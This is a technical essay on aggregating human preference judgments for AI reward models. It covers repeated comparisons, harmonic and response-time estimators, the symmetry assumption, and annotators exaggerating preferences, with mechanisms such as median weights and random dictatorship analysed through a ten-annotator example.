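W is the number of times the person picked A, and H(k) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H(0) = 0. Four wins out of five give H(4) − H(1) = 1.08, and five out of five give H(5) − H(0) = 2.28. Here is how this compares with the ordinary log-odds:

| Choices of A out of 5 | Harmonic estimate, times β | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
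| 4 | 1.08 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.28 | infinite |

The harmonic estimate is always finite, so the developer can average it over people. Any one person's estimate is very noisy, but its expected value is exactly the first d terms of the sum. Averaging over a large group therefore cancels out the noise and leaves only the error from the missing terms.

In the ten-annotator example, the missing terms are a serious problem. These are the expected estimates at a β of 1:

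| Repeats per person | Estimate of a 1-point gap | Estimate of a 7-point gap | B's estimated average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 2.28 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.92 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.10 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.75 | 1.32 |

With five repeats per person, the right response comes out ahead, but its estimated lead is less than a third of the 7-point gap. The developer would need about 9,600 people for a lead that small to exceed two standard errors. With a hundred repeats per person, 46 people would be enough, and they would make less than a tenth as many choices in total.

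Intermediate responses can further reduce the number of choices needed. Suppose three of these responses divide each person's gap between A and B into four equal steps, and everyone judges each step five times. B's expected lead is then about 1.1 points after 20 choices per person, compared with 0.37 if all 20 choices are between A and B. Evenly spaced responses may be hard to find, since people who disagree about A and B may also disagree about what lies between them.

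### How the required repeats grow

The number of repeats depends on how small a difference in average utility the developer wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao call this difference Δ. They compare the harmonic method with a simpler one that estimates each person's gap by maximum likelihood, keeps it within the possible range, and averages the results.

The simpler method is biased. If someone already has the largest possible gap, chance can push the estimate down but not up, so the estimate is too low on average. With d repeats, the bias can be on the order of 1/√d, so getting it below Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

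The harmonic method's missing terms shrink exponentially with d, so it needs on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats. Halving Δ quadruples the number of repeats the simple method needs but adds only a fixed number for the harmonic method.

Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth. The chance that a person picks A in w specific repeats out of d, and B in the rest, is pʷ(1 − p)ᵈ⁻ʷ, which has no power of p higher than d. A population's results therefore depend only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ. Two populations can share all these averages and still have opposite average gaps. With β = 1 on the example's scale, five repeats cannot distinguish certain populations whose average gaps are about a quarter of a point in opposite directions.

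Another method uses a random draw after each answer to determine whether to ask the same person again. Fewer people answer enough questions to count toward the later terms of the sum, so those terms get proportionally more weight. The estimate uses only unbroken runs of the same response from the start, so once someone has picked each response at least once, their further answers don't affect it.

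Aiyer and Shao tested the methods in simulations with five models, utilities between 0 and 1, and a β of 1. The table gives the first number of repeats they tried that put all five models in the right order, assuming unlimited people, for the population with the most varied preferences:

| Δ | Simple average | Harmonic | Random stopping (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
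| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |

A more realistic test divided prompts from Chatbot Arena into 30 groups and estimated five models' scores in each group. With the actual mix of prompts, a single comparison was enough for all three methods in the table. The simple method struggled only when the groups were reweighted to make the problem hard. It then needed 96 repeats, while the harmonic method needed 4. These results suggest that single choices may often produce the right order. But the experiment pooled all users within each group of prompts, so it left out disagreements between people who ask about the same thing.

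Getting the order right also took many samples. In the hard version, with 32 repeats for each combination of user and task, the harmonic method ranked all five models correctly in 60% of simulations with 100,000 combinations and in 99.95% with a million.

These small numbers of repeats are enough only if annotators are very noisy. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a β of 1, someone who finds A perfect and B worthless picks A only 73% of the time. In that setting, about two extra repeats halve the largest possible error from the missing terms. If the same person picked A 99% of the time, halving that error would take about 70 extra repeats. Random stopping has the same weakness. For the ten annotators at a β of 1, the version without an upper limit would need more than 1,000 repeats per person on average to keep its guarantee.

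### What two answers per person can show

Even two answers per person reveal something that anonymous choices hide. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three very different populations that would all split evenly between A and B:

- Everyone wavers and is equally likely to pick either.
- Half the people always pick A and the other half always pick B.
- Nobody has a preference, and the forced choice makes them guess.

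Anonymous forced choices show only the net direction, the share of choices for A minus the share for B. To tell wavering from a lasting split, the developer can ask people the same question twice and check whether one person's two answers differ less often than two people's answers do. In the example at a β of 1, two people disagree 50% of the time, but the same person changes their answer only 28% of the time. If everyone preferred A by 0.05 points, both figures would be 50%.

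Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two rates equals half of what they call persistent disagreement, the variance between people in the net direction of their choices. This variance measures division better than it measures intensity. Two camps with gaps of 5 points would give almost the same value as two camps with gaps of 10, because people in either case would nearly always stick to their answers.

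Letting people abstain reveals how many have no strict preference. Repeated comparisons alone can't show this, because someone who wavers and someone who guesses both change their answers often. In theory, guessing doesn't bias the average gap, since a guesser's log-odds are zero. But real annotators may not guess at random. Someone who doesn't care and always clicks the left response would appear to have an extremely strong preference. An abstain button gives that person a better option, and switching the order of the responses between repeats would expose the habit.

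Neither addition explains why people disagree. Saravanan and colleagues note that an abstention may indicate a tie, a refusal, or a feeling that the responses are not comparable. Persistent disagreement may come from different values or different readings of the instructions.

### Using annotator identity and response times

A developer who records identities can learn something without asking the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person on any two questions. From these, they train a model to predict how likely one person is to make both choices, then use it to estimate how much people's gaps vary. This lets them add a correction to standard training:

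pooled win rate ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gaps

Here σ is the logistic function, σ″ measures its curvature, and the gaps are already multiplied by β. In the example with β = 0.5, the average gap alone implies a 66.8% win rate for B, and the correction lowers this to 54.3%, close to the true 55.5%. With β = 1, the correction lowers the implied rate from 80.2% to 15.8%, far below the true 48.8%. The approximation works when people differ moderately but fails when a minority feels very strongly.

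Shirali and colleagues also consider a developer who can have every type of person judge every pair. If each of the ten annotators is a separate type, the developer can use only the rounds in which all ten agree. The chance that all pick B, divided by the chance that all pick A, is the exponential of β times their total gap. Their gaps total 14 points, so if β is 1, the logarithm of this ratio is 14, and dividing it by ten gives the correct average of 1.4. But all ten would pick B in only about one of every 10,000 rounds, and they would practically never all pick A.

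This waste is hard to avoid. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training objective that skips the reward model and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

One experiment tested the unanimity method on an 8-billion-parameter language model with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% with standard training to 93.9% with the unanimity method. However, the unanimity method had an advantage in this comparison because it kept drawing choices on each pair until all three types agreed, while standard training used one choice per pair.

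Response times may make repeats unnecessary. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) assumes that evidence for one response or the other builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold. The more the person prefers one response, the faster this tends to happen, so a quick choice suggests a stronger preference than a slow one. If b is the threshold, the resulting choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a β of 2b.

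Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by its response time and prove that the result approaches the true average gap, even when each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. They can also estimate the threshold from the response times if everyone has the same one. *Time will tell* (2018) had already argued, similarly, that response times in a varied population can reveal which option has the higher utilitarian welfare.

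The new method worked on simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards. Its use for AI responses is less certain, because annotators may spend most of their time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time not spent deciding, but this time may vary greatly between fast and slow readers. More cautious people may also have a higher threshold, which would make their preferences look weaker.

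### Assuming that preferences are symmetric

Single choices are enough to find the better response if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, as *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes. For each person whose utility gap between responses A and B is 3 points above the average, there is another whose gap is 3 points below it. If the average gap is zero, these two people's choices balance out and A's pooled win rate is 50%. Any average preference for A raises that rate above 50%, so the majority of choices always favors the response with the higher average utility.

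The sign estimator trains the reward model to score the majority's choice higher on as many pairs as possible. Unlike standard training, it does not fit the model to the size of each majority. Aouad and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, standard training gives the least weight to people whose choices are nearly certain, who may be the ones who care most.

The estimator recovers the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between them. It also learns slowly. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for many common estimators.

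Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over another. The sign estimator disagreed with the true average preference on about 8% of pairs, compared with about 12% for standard training. This result is encouraging because the simulated preferences were not required to be symmetric. But the preferences also varied little between people, and for a typical question, two people's chances of picking a given response were only about 10 percentage points apart.

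The symmetry assumption fails in the ten-annotator example. On average, the annotators prefer B by 1.4 points, but seven of them are 2.4 points below that average and three are 5.6 points above it. At a β of 1, 51.2% of choices favor A, so the sign estimator would wrongly pick A. Aouad and colleagues use almost the same population, with 70% mildly on one side and 30% strongly on the other, to show how standard training fails. Their own method would also fail on it if there were only two responses. Assuming symmetry excludes populations with a mild majority and a passionate minority, where intensity matters most.

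A good fit to the data also does not show that a model has recovered average intensity. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what a Bradley–Terry model learns from pooled comparisons, without assuming symmetry. The data determine only the win rate for each pair. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these rates exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses in the data are statistically independent. Creating the better response by editing the worse one could break this condition. When the condition fails, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, and more data does not remove the remaining error.

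Even a perfect fit can mislead, since a model that matches B's 48.8% win rate in the example has to score A higher.

### Collecting repeats from real annotators

A developer who wants to average intensities first has to record who made each choice, though a random code can replace the person's name. Existing data may contain too few choices per person. Aiyer and Shao point out that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

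Repeating every pair would cost too much, so the developer has to choose a subset. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's views on how robots should behave, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios. For preference data, the developer could show a random sample of pairs twice, then ask for more repeats where different people disagree with each other much more often than individuals change their own answers. Repeating only the pairs with win rates near 50% would be a mistake, because in the example B's win rate can be as low as 30% even though B has the higher average utility.

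The repeats must also be independent, as both Aiyer and Shao and Saravanan and colleagues assume. Memory is the obvious threat. If all ten annotators remembered their first answer and gave it five times, the harmonic estimate would put A ahead by 0.05 points, because five copies of an answer contain no more information than one. At a β of 1, A would come out ahead if about 40% of the annotators in each group did this. (A strategic annotator might also repeat an answer on purpose, which no delay can prevent.)

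A gap of a few days may be enough to stop people from simply repeating their earlier answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response only 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for the 46 pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". This difference would be expected if stronger preferences produce steadier choices, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie.

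Reversing the order of the responses makes it harder for annotators to recognize a pair or repeat a click from habit. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined this with a long delay and found that annotators' answers were highly stable. However, the annotators were rating how similar two responses were, and preferences may be less stable.

Mood can also make repeats depend on each other. Someone who is impatient one afternoon may favor the shorter response every time they see the pair that day. The developer can check for this by comparing how often repeats agree when they are from the same day and when they are from different days. If same-day repeats agree more often, it is better to spread the repeats across days. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) mentions models that allow errors to be correlated over time, but says they are not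 straightforward to estimate.

The developer then needs a value for β. Aiyer and Shao assume it is known and the same for everyone. If it is the same, a wrong value scales all the gaps equally and does not change which response comes out ahead, so the developer can set it to 1. If it differs between people, the developer needs a separate value for each person, for example from a calibration pair.

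The last step is to calculate each person's harmonic estimate, divide it by β, and take a plain average. *RobotEQ 3.0* instead gives more weight to participants whose repeated answers are more consistent. That makes sense if inconsistency is a sign of carelessness, but people with mild preferences are inconsistent too. In the example, with a β of 1, the three who prefer B would repeat their earlier choice 99.8% of the time, and the other seven 61%. Using these rates as weights would count intensity twice and raise B's average lead from 1.4 points to 2.3, even if the developer had measured every gap perfectly.

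## Protecting recovered intensities against exaggeration

In a single forced choice, an annotator who wants A to win can only vote for it. But if the developer infers preference strength from how often the annotator picks A in repeated comparisons, the annotator can also control how strong the preference looks. At a β of 1, someone who prefers A by 1 point would normally pick it in about 73% of repeats, but they could pick it every time.

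Suppose the developer shows each of the ten annotators the pair five times and adds up the harmonic estimates. Picking A four times out of five gives an estimate of 1.08/β, and picking it five times gives 2.28/β, whatever the true gap. Each extra choice of A helps A regardless of what the other nine do, so the incentive is the same as with averaged ratings. These are the expected totals at a β of 1:

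| Who deliberately picks their favorite every time | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.50 | 6.83 | B |
| One of the seven who prefer A | 7.85 | 6.83 | A |
| All seven | 15.98 | 6.83 | A |
| All ten | 15.98 | 6.85 | A |

One exaggerator is enough to reverse the result. If all ten people exaggerate, each side's total is its vote count, seven or three, multiplied by 2.28. The developer has then collected five times as many choices and gets the same result as a majority vote.

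If everyone answers honestly, 100 repeats per person widen B's lead to 15.3 against 7.0, and it then takes two exaggerators to overturn it. Two are enough because more repeats also raise the highest possible estimate, from 2.28 to 5.19.

These annotators never pick a response they like less, so it is debatable whether they are lying. An honest person with a mild preference and no noise would produce the same data. Even an instruction to "choose carefully" could make mild preferences look strong by reducing noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a reading of the model in which each annotator's choice is fixed and the randomness comes only from differences between annotators. On that reading, an honest annotator who repeats a comparison always gives the same answer, so the repeats provide no information about intensity.

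### Exaggeration in pooled training

Standard training pools everybody's choices instead of estimating each person's gap, but consistent annotators still gain influence. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that samples responses with probabilities given by its fitted scores. They prove that if annotators choose according to a Bradley–Terry model, anyone gains by acting as if all their utilities were larger. Exaggerating more always works better, so there is no best report.

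In the ten-annotator example, a model trained on honest choices at a β of 1 would give response A about 51% of the time. If one of the seven annotators who prefer A always picked it, this would rise to 54%, and if all seven did, it would rise to 70%. The three who prefer B could do almost nothing to offset this by exaggerating, because they already pick B 99.9% of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the incentive to exaggerate disappears if everybody always picks the response they prefer, because nobody can appear any more certain than that. But the choices then contain no information about intensity.

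### False rankings and extra answers

With three or more responses, annotators can also gain by giving false answers about responses other than their favorite. In the four-response example, two of the seven who prefer A could make A win by ranking B below C and D.

This is riskier than exaggerating. If all seven did it, C's Borda score would rise from 43% to 67%, almost level with A's 70%, although C is nobody's favorite. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any voting rule that involves no chance and can elect at least three options, either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

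In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from misreporting using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. They grouped people by favorite movie and let one group at a time misreport. On average, misreporting raised the chance that the method would recommend the group's favorite by 6.1 percentage points under standard training and by 1.2 under Nash learning.

Annotators can also gain influence by answering more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that their pooled model affects everyone's utility in the same way as a lottery that answers each question by drawing one of the annotators who judged it and copying that person's choice. Someone who supplies three times as many judgments is three times as likely to be drawn. If the three who prefer B each judged the pair three times and the other seven each judged it once, B would win 9 of the 16 choices, assuming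 no noise.

The extra answers help the better response in this case, and people who care more may well be willing to do more work. But people with a lot of free time could do the same for a response they barely prefer. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that contributors who understand how the developer combines their answers can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to supply.

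### How one annotator can ruin the result

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine strategic annotators in a more general setting. They describe each response by a list of features, such as length or politeness, and each annotator by a list of weights. A response's utility for an annotator is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the annotator's weight for it. Annotators make only binary choices. Honest annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, while strategic annotators choose as if they had different weights.

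One of the methods they examine estimates each annotator's weights and then maximizes total utility. They prove that a single strategic annotator can make it fail almost completely. Here is a simplified version with ten annotators, where no weight can be above 9:

- Nine annotators value only the first feature, at 1 point per unit. The tenth values only the second feature, also at 1 point per unit. Nobody cares about the third.
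- Response A has 0.99 units of the first feature. Response B has 0.01 units of the second and 1 unit of the third.

A's true total is 8.91 points, and B's is 0.01. But suppose the tenth annotator makes every choice as if the third feature were worth 9 points per unit and nothing else mattered. B's total then appears to be 9, so the method selects B over A. The tenth annotator gains 0.01 points as a result, while the other nine lose a total of 8.91.

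Maximizing the utility of the worst-off annotator doesn't prevent exaggeration either. Suppose option A gives each of two annotators a utility of 0.5, while option B gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.375. If both report honestly, the method picks A. If the first annotator pretends that A is worth nothing to them, the method picks B, and the first annotator gains 0.25.

### The price of a guarantee

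A developer could insist on a truthful rule, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this can be very costly. With k annotators, any truthful method delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable average utility in the worst case. For ten annotators, that is 10%. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Give every response its own feature, so that annotators can value the responses in any way they like. A truthful training method then also works as a truthful voting rule.
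2. By the theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, such a rule must follow a dictator if it involves no chance and can choose at least three responses. If it does involve chance, a later result by Gibbard says that it must be a lottery over two kinds of rule: those that follow one person, and those that only ever choose between two fixed responses.
3. Suppose each of the ten annotators has a different favorite, worth 1 point to them, but all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 points to each. Everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total utility of 9.9 points, compared with about 1 for any of the favorites.
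4. A rule that follows one person picks that person's favorite. Rules limited to two responses hardly help, because if there are enough possible compromises, at least one of them has almost no chance of being chosen. The proof makes that one the shared second choice.

The example is artificial, but the loss is a realistic concern. A developer training one model for people who disagree would often want a response that everyone finds nearly as good as their favorite, but a truthful rule may fail to select it.

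If all utilities are nonnegative, no truthful rule has a better worst-case guarantee than picking an annotator at random and choosing that person's favorite response. Each of the k annotators has a 1/k chance of being picked, so the expected total utility is at least 1/k of the sum of what each annotator's favorite is worth to them. No single response can have a total utility above that sum.

### Taking the median of each annotator's fitted weights

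Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that gives up some of the guarantee of truthfulness:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's choices separately, to estimate their weights and a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
3. Train the model to do as well as possible by these medians, assuming the least favorable values within the margins of error.

In the previous example, nine of the ten annotators give the third feature a weight of zero, so its median weight stays at zero whatever the tenth annotator claims.

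The method assumes that training can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The model then increases every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and reduces every feature with a negative one. This amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, because a median is positive when more than half of the annotators have positive weights. Annotators who like a feature therefore can't increase it further by exaggerating how much they like it.

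A median of ratings doesn't give the same protection, because an annotator can make A win by giving B a falsely low rating. Here, each annotator's weight already describes which way they want to move a feature, and the median only determines the direction.

Real features are often linked; a more detailed answer, for example, is usually longer. If the model has to trade one feature off against another, the size of each median matters as well as its sign, so annotators may again gain by misreporting.

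Even with independent features, the method is only approximately truthful, because the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy choices. An annotator who slightly likes a feature may appear to dislike it by chance, and can reduce that risk by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gain from exaggerating. It shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound is weaker if the developer can learn little from a person's comparisons about the kinds of response the model might produce.

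The median gives an intense minority no extra influence. Suppose the ten annotators disagree about a single feature, which seven weight at 1 and three at −7. The median is 1, so the model includes the feature, and the group loses 14 points, as it would under a majority vote.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that their method approaches the best possible policy as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This requires the median weight to approach the mean, as it does if preferences are symmetric. They assume only that the weights come from a distribution with few extreme values, which does not guarantee that the median approaches the mean. In a larger population with the same seven-to-three split, the median would still favor A by 1 point while the mean favored B by 1.4.

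### Random dictatorship and proportional rules

Random dictatorship picks one annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule is truthful. They prove the same for any rule that decides each question by a separate vote, as long as an extra vote for a response never hurts that response. Votes can have different weights, but the developer has to set the weights without using the annotators' reports, so intensities recovered from those reports can't be used as weights.

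In the ten-annotator example, random dictatorship chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, for an expected average utility of 5.22, compared with 4.8 for majority rule and 6.2 for always choosing B. But B's 30% chance depends only on how many annotators prefer it, not on how strongly they do. If all ten annotators had gaps of 1, A would be the better response, and random dictatorship would still choose B 30% of the time.

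Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model that varies its answers can give each person the same expected utility as the lottery, or come arbitrarily close to it, so a developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each person. Users of such a model would sometimes get different answers to the same question.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship has no worst-case guarantee if some utilities can be negative. In their bad case, a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference in the opposite direction. This does not contradict the 1/k guarantee, which requires that no utility be below zero. They measure utility relative to choosing at random, so a person's utility is negative if the outcome is worse for them than a random choice.

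In four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable utility. This is encouraging, but the utility estimates came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person's choices. A strong preference expressed through noisy choices would look weak in these data, so the true losses could be larger.

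Random dictatorship also requires the developer to know who made which choices. When there are many responses, the share of people who like each one best can't be calculated from pooled win rates. Kim and colleagues instead use the win rates to set an upper limit on that share. If a response wins only 30% of comparisons against some other response, it can't be the favorite of more than 30% of people. Their method makes the model produce each response in proportion to its lowest win rate.

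In the four-response example without noise, the lowest win rates are 70% for A, 30% for B and zero for C and D. The model would therefore produce A 70% of the time and B 30%, which matches the shares of people who like each one best. Neither group could increase its favorite's share by misreporting.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the people who share a favorite make up a fraction w of the population, misreporting can't raise that favorite's share above (w + 1)/2. For a group of 30%, the limit is 65%. The limit is loose, and it doesn't make honesty the best strategy for each person. Standard training has no such limit, so in the worst case even a small group could get its favorite chosen every time.

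On the movie data, a group that misreported gained less than 0.1 percentage points under a version of the method that slightly favors widely liked movies. Recommendations from the fully proportional version beat randomly chosen movies in only 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for standard training. Like random dictatorship, the method gives a 30% minority the same share whether its members care a little or a lot.

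### Limiting how much one person can claim

A developer who still wants to use recovered intensities can reduce the risk of exaggeration but not remove it. (Making annotators pay for strong claims is a separate approach.)

The simplest precaution is clipping, which means capping each person's estimated gap. The table assumes that the developer has enough repeats to measure honest gaps exactly and that exaggerators always reach the cap:

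| Cap on each gap | Honest total for A | Honest total for B | Exaggerators needed for A to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 | none |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 21 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 21 | 2 |
| 20 | 7 | 21 | 1 |

A high cap lets one exaggerator outweigh everybody else. But a low cap mostly cuts the estimates of the three people who honestly feel strongly, and a cap of 2 makes A win even if nobody exaggerates. The best cap here equals the largest true gap, which the developer doesn't know. The harmonic estimate has a built-in cap, which is 2.28/β with five repeats, so the developer partly sets the cap by choosing how many repeats to collect.

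### Giving every annotator equal weight

To stop people from gaining influence by answering more often, the developer can first estimate each person's gap and then average over people, as the harmonic method does. This makes the average noisier, because someone who answered five times counts as much as someone who answered fifty times.

Recording who made each choice also raises privacy concerns. *BA-DPO* (2026), which describes a method for correcting annotators' individual biases, recommends treating their identifiers and bias estimates as personal data. Weighting annotators equally also fails if one person can open several accounts.

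Even if everyone is honest and does the same amount of work, whoever assigns the tasks can influence the result. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows this with existing judgments of whether chatbot responses are safe. In one experiment, 104 people each judged three of 104 responses. The researchers used people's past judgments to predict who would call which response unsafe, then assigned the tasks to get as many "unsafe" judgments as possible. Each response still had three judges with the same mix of genders.

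A model trained on these judgments flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignment ignored past judgments. With a different split of the same data, the shares were 5% and 0%, so the size of the effect varies greatly. In a similar experiment on hazards in traffic videos, Liu and colleagues could reduce this influence by fixing some of the assignments with a rule that didn't use people's judgments.

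Assigning tasks at random would prevent this kind of steering and also stop annotators from picking the comparisons they most want to influence, but the developer could no longer match people to topics they know well.

### Hiding the repeats

If annotators recognize a pair, they may deliberately repeat their earlier answer. Mixing repeats with other tasks makes this harder. Delays and reversed order do too, and they also help keep honest repeats independent. Showing 5% of the pairs five times instead of once would add 20% to the total number of choices.

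Hidden repeats are less useful against people who follow a rule. A party activist who always picks the answer that favors their party doesn't need to remember the pair to answer it the same way again. Hidden repeats should work better when the responses differ subtly and annotators would have to think again to find the one they prefer.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers as infeasible with anonymous users. It instead uses differences in quality between models to decide which users' comparisons to filter out or give less weight. This may catch careless users, but someone who exaggerates a real preference could still look reliable.

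### Looking for implausible consistency

If the developer discarded every annotator who gave the same answer on all repeats, this would usually remove the minority whose strong preferences the repeats were supposed to reveal. With five repeats and a β of 1, each of the seven who prefer A has a 21% chance of giving five identical answers, while each of the three who prefer B has a 99.5% chance. The developer would therefore discard one or two of the seven on average, but almost always all three of the others.

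Discarding annotators who are too inconsistent is also risky. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's view of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing them also shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those removed may have been careless, but others may just have had mild preferences. Such a filter also rewards deliberate consistency.

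Comparing each person's answers across many pairs is safer. Most people are sure about some pairs and unsure about others, so someone who is always sure, even when choosing between two paraphrases of the same answer, is worth checking. The developer must pay for extra comparisons that teach the model very little. The test can also flag an honest person who always prefers the shorter answer, and it can miss someone who strategically exaggerates on only a few important topics.

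As with ratings, the developer can check whether exaggeration is common by telling a random half of the annotators that their choices will affect the model and the other half that their choices are only for research. If repeated comparisons agree noticeably more often in the first half, those annotators are probably exaggerating, or at least choosing more carefully because the result matters to them. Either way, their choice frequencies would overstate their preferences relative to those of the research group. The main drawback is that the developer can't train on the research group's choices without breaking its promise.

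## Choosing between binary choices and formats that ask for strength

A developer who trusts the annotators can ask how strong their preferences are instead of inferring strength from repeated choices. Whether to ask depends on how much the answers improve the trained model and how much damage annotators could do by exaggerating.

### What honest answers about strength add

Strength matters even if a model has to please only one person. Whitfill and Slocum prove that choices between responses can't always show which of two models someone prefers. Here is the proof, with a medical error and a matter of style as the example:

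1. Two models give different answers to only two prompts. Model 1 is better on one because it avoids a medical error, and Model 2 is better on the other because its style is more polished.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on the better answer to each prompt. One cares more about the medical error and prefers Model 1, while the other cares more about style and prefers Model 2.
3. Both developers make the same choices, so a training method receives the same data from each and has to pick the same model. For one of them, that is the wrong model.

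More choices of this kind don't help, because the two developers would make the same ones. But the result assumes that people choose without noise, so that choice frequencies contain no information about strength of preference. It also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A single choice between the two improvements would distinguish the developers.

Training does involve such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The average fit improved on 100 examples that were not in the training data, but it worsened for 27% of them.

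To measure preference strength, five hired labelers, some students and some freelancers, compared responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They ranked the two responses and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get the better one. For some of the 25,000 judgments, they instead compared the improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse response was just an error message. In one with a low value (0.13), both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

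The table compares training on plain choices with training on the stated amounts:

| Measure | Choices | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the model that labelers prefer as a whole | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favors the preferred response on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

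The first row is the most direct test. Its two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge each model as a whole. The two training methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases. In those 48, training on amounts picked the preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for training on choices.

The other rows are from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Training on amounts hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but the model got more of the important ones right and did worse on style. The gain depended on how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. With the three settings that Whitfill and Slocum tried, the lead in the second row was 0, 0.5 and 15 percentage points. The evidence supports asking for strength when annotators are honest, but a developer can't count on a large improvement.

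### Stated amounts when people disagree

Whitfill and Slocum want to learn a single preference, the developer's, and paid the labelers bonuses for agreeing with one another. The bonuses suit that purpose, but in the ten-annotator example they would discourage the three who prefer B from saying so. Even with the bonuses, the labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several labelers judged.

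Labelers also didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite findings from experimental economics that people state roughly similar amounts whether or not they have to pay. This is reassuring about honest labelers, but less so about someone who gains influence by naming a higher amount that they know they will never have to pay.

Dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation gives some protection against exaggeration. If an annotator multiplies every amount by ten, the standard deviation also grows tenfold, so the scaled amounts stay the same. But exaggerating on selected pairs still works. Suppose an annotator's honest amounts for five pairs are $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. The standard deviation is 1.41, so the first pair counts for 0.71 after scaling. If the annotator claims $10 for that pair, the standard deviation rises to 2.79 and the pair counts for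 3.59, about five times as much.

With only five pairs, exaggerating one makes the other four count about half as much as before. With 500 pairs, a hundred at each amount, this effect almost disappears. Raising a single $1 to $10 increases that pair's scaled value from 0.71 to 6.92 and lowers all the others by only 2%.

### Graded labels

Grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" are more common than amounts of money. However, *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) reports that many major open projects reduce them to two or three levels before training. A developer who wants to keep the grades has to turn them into numbers.

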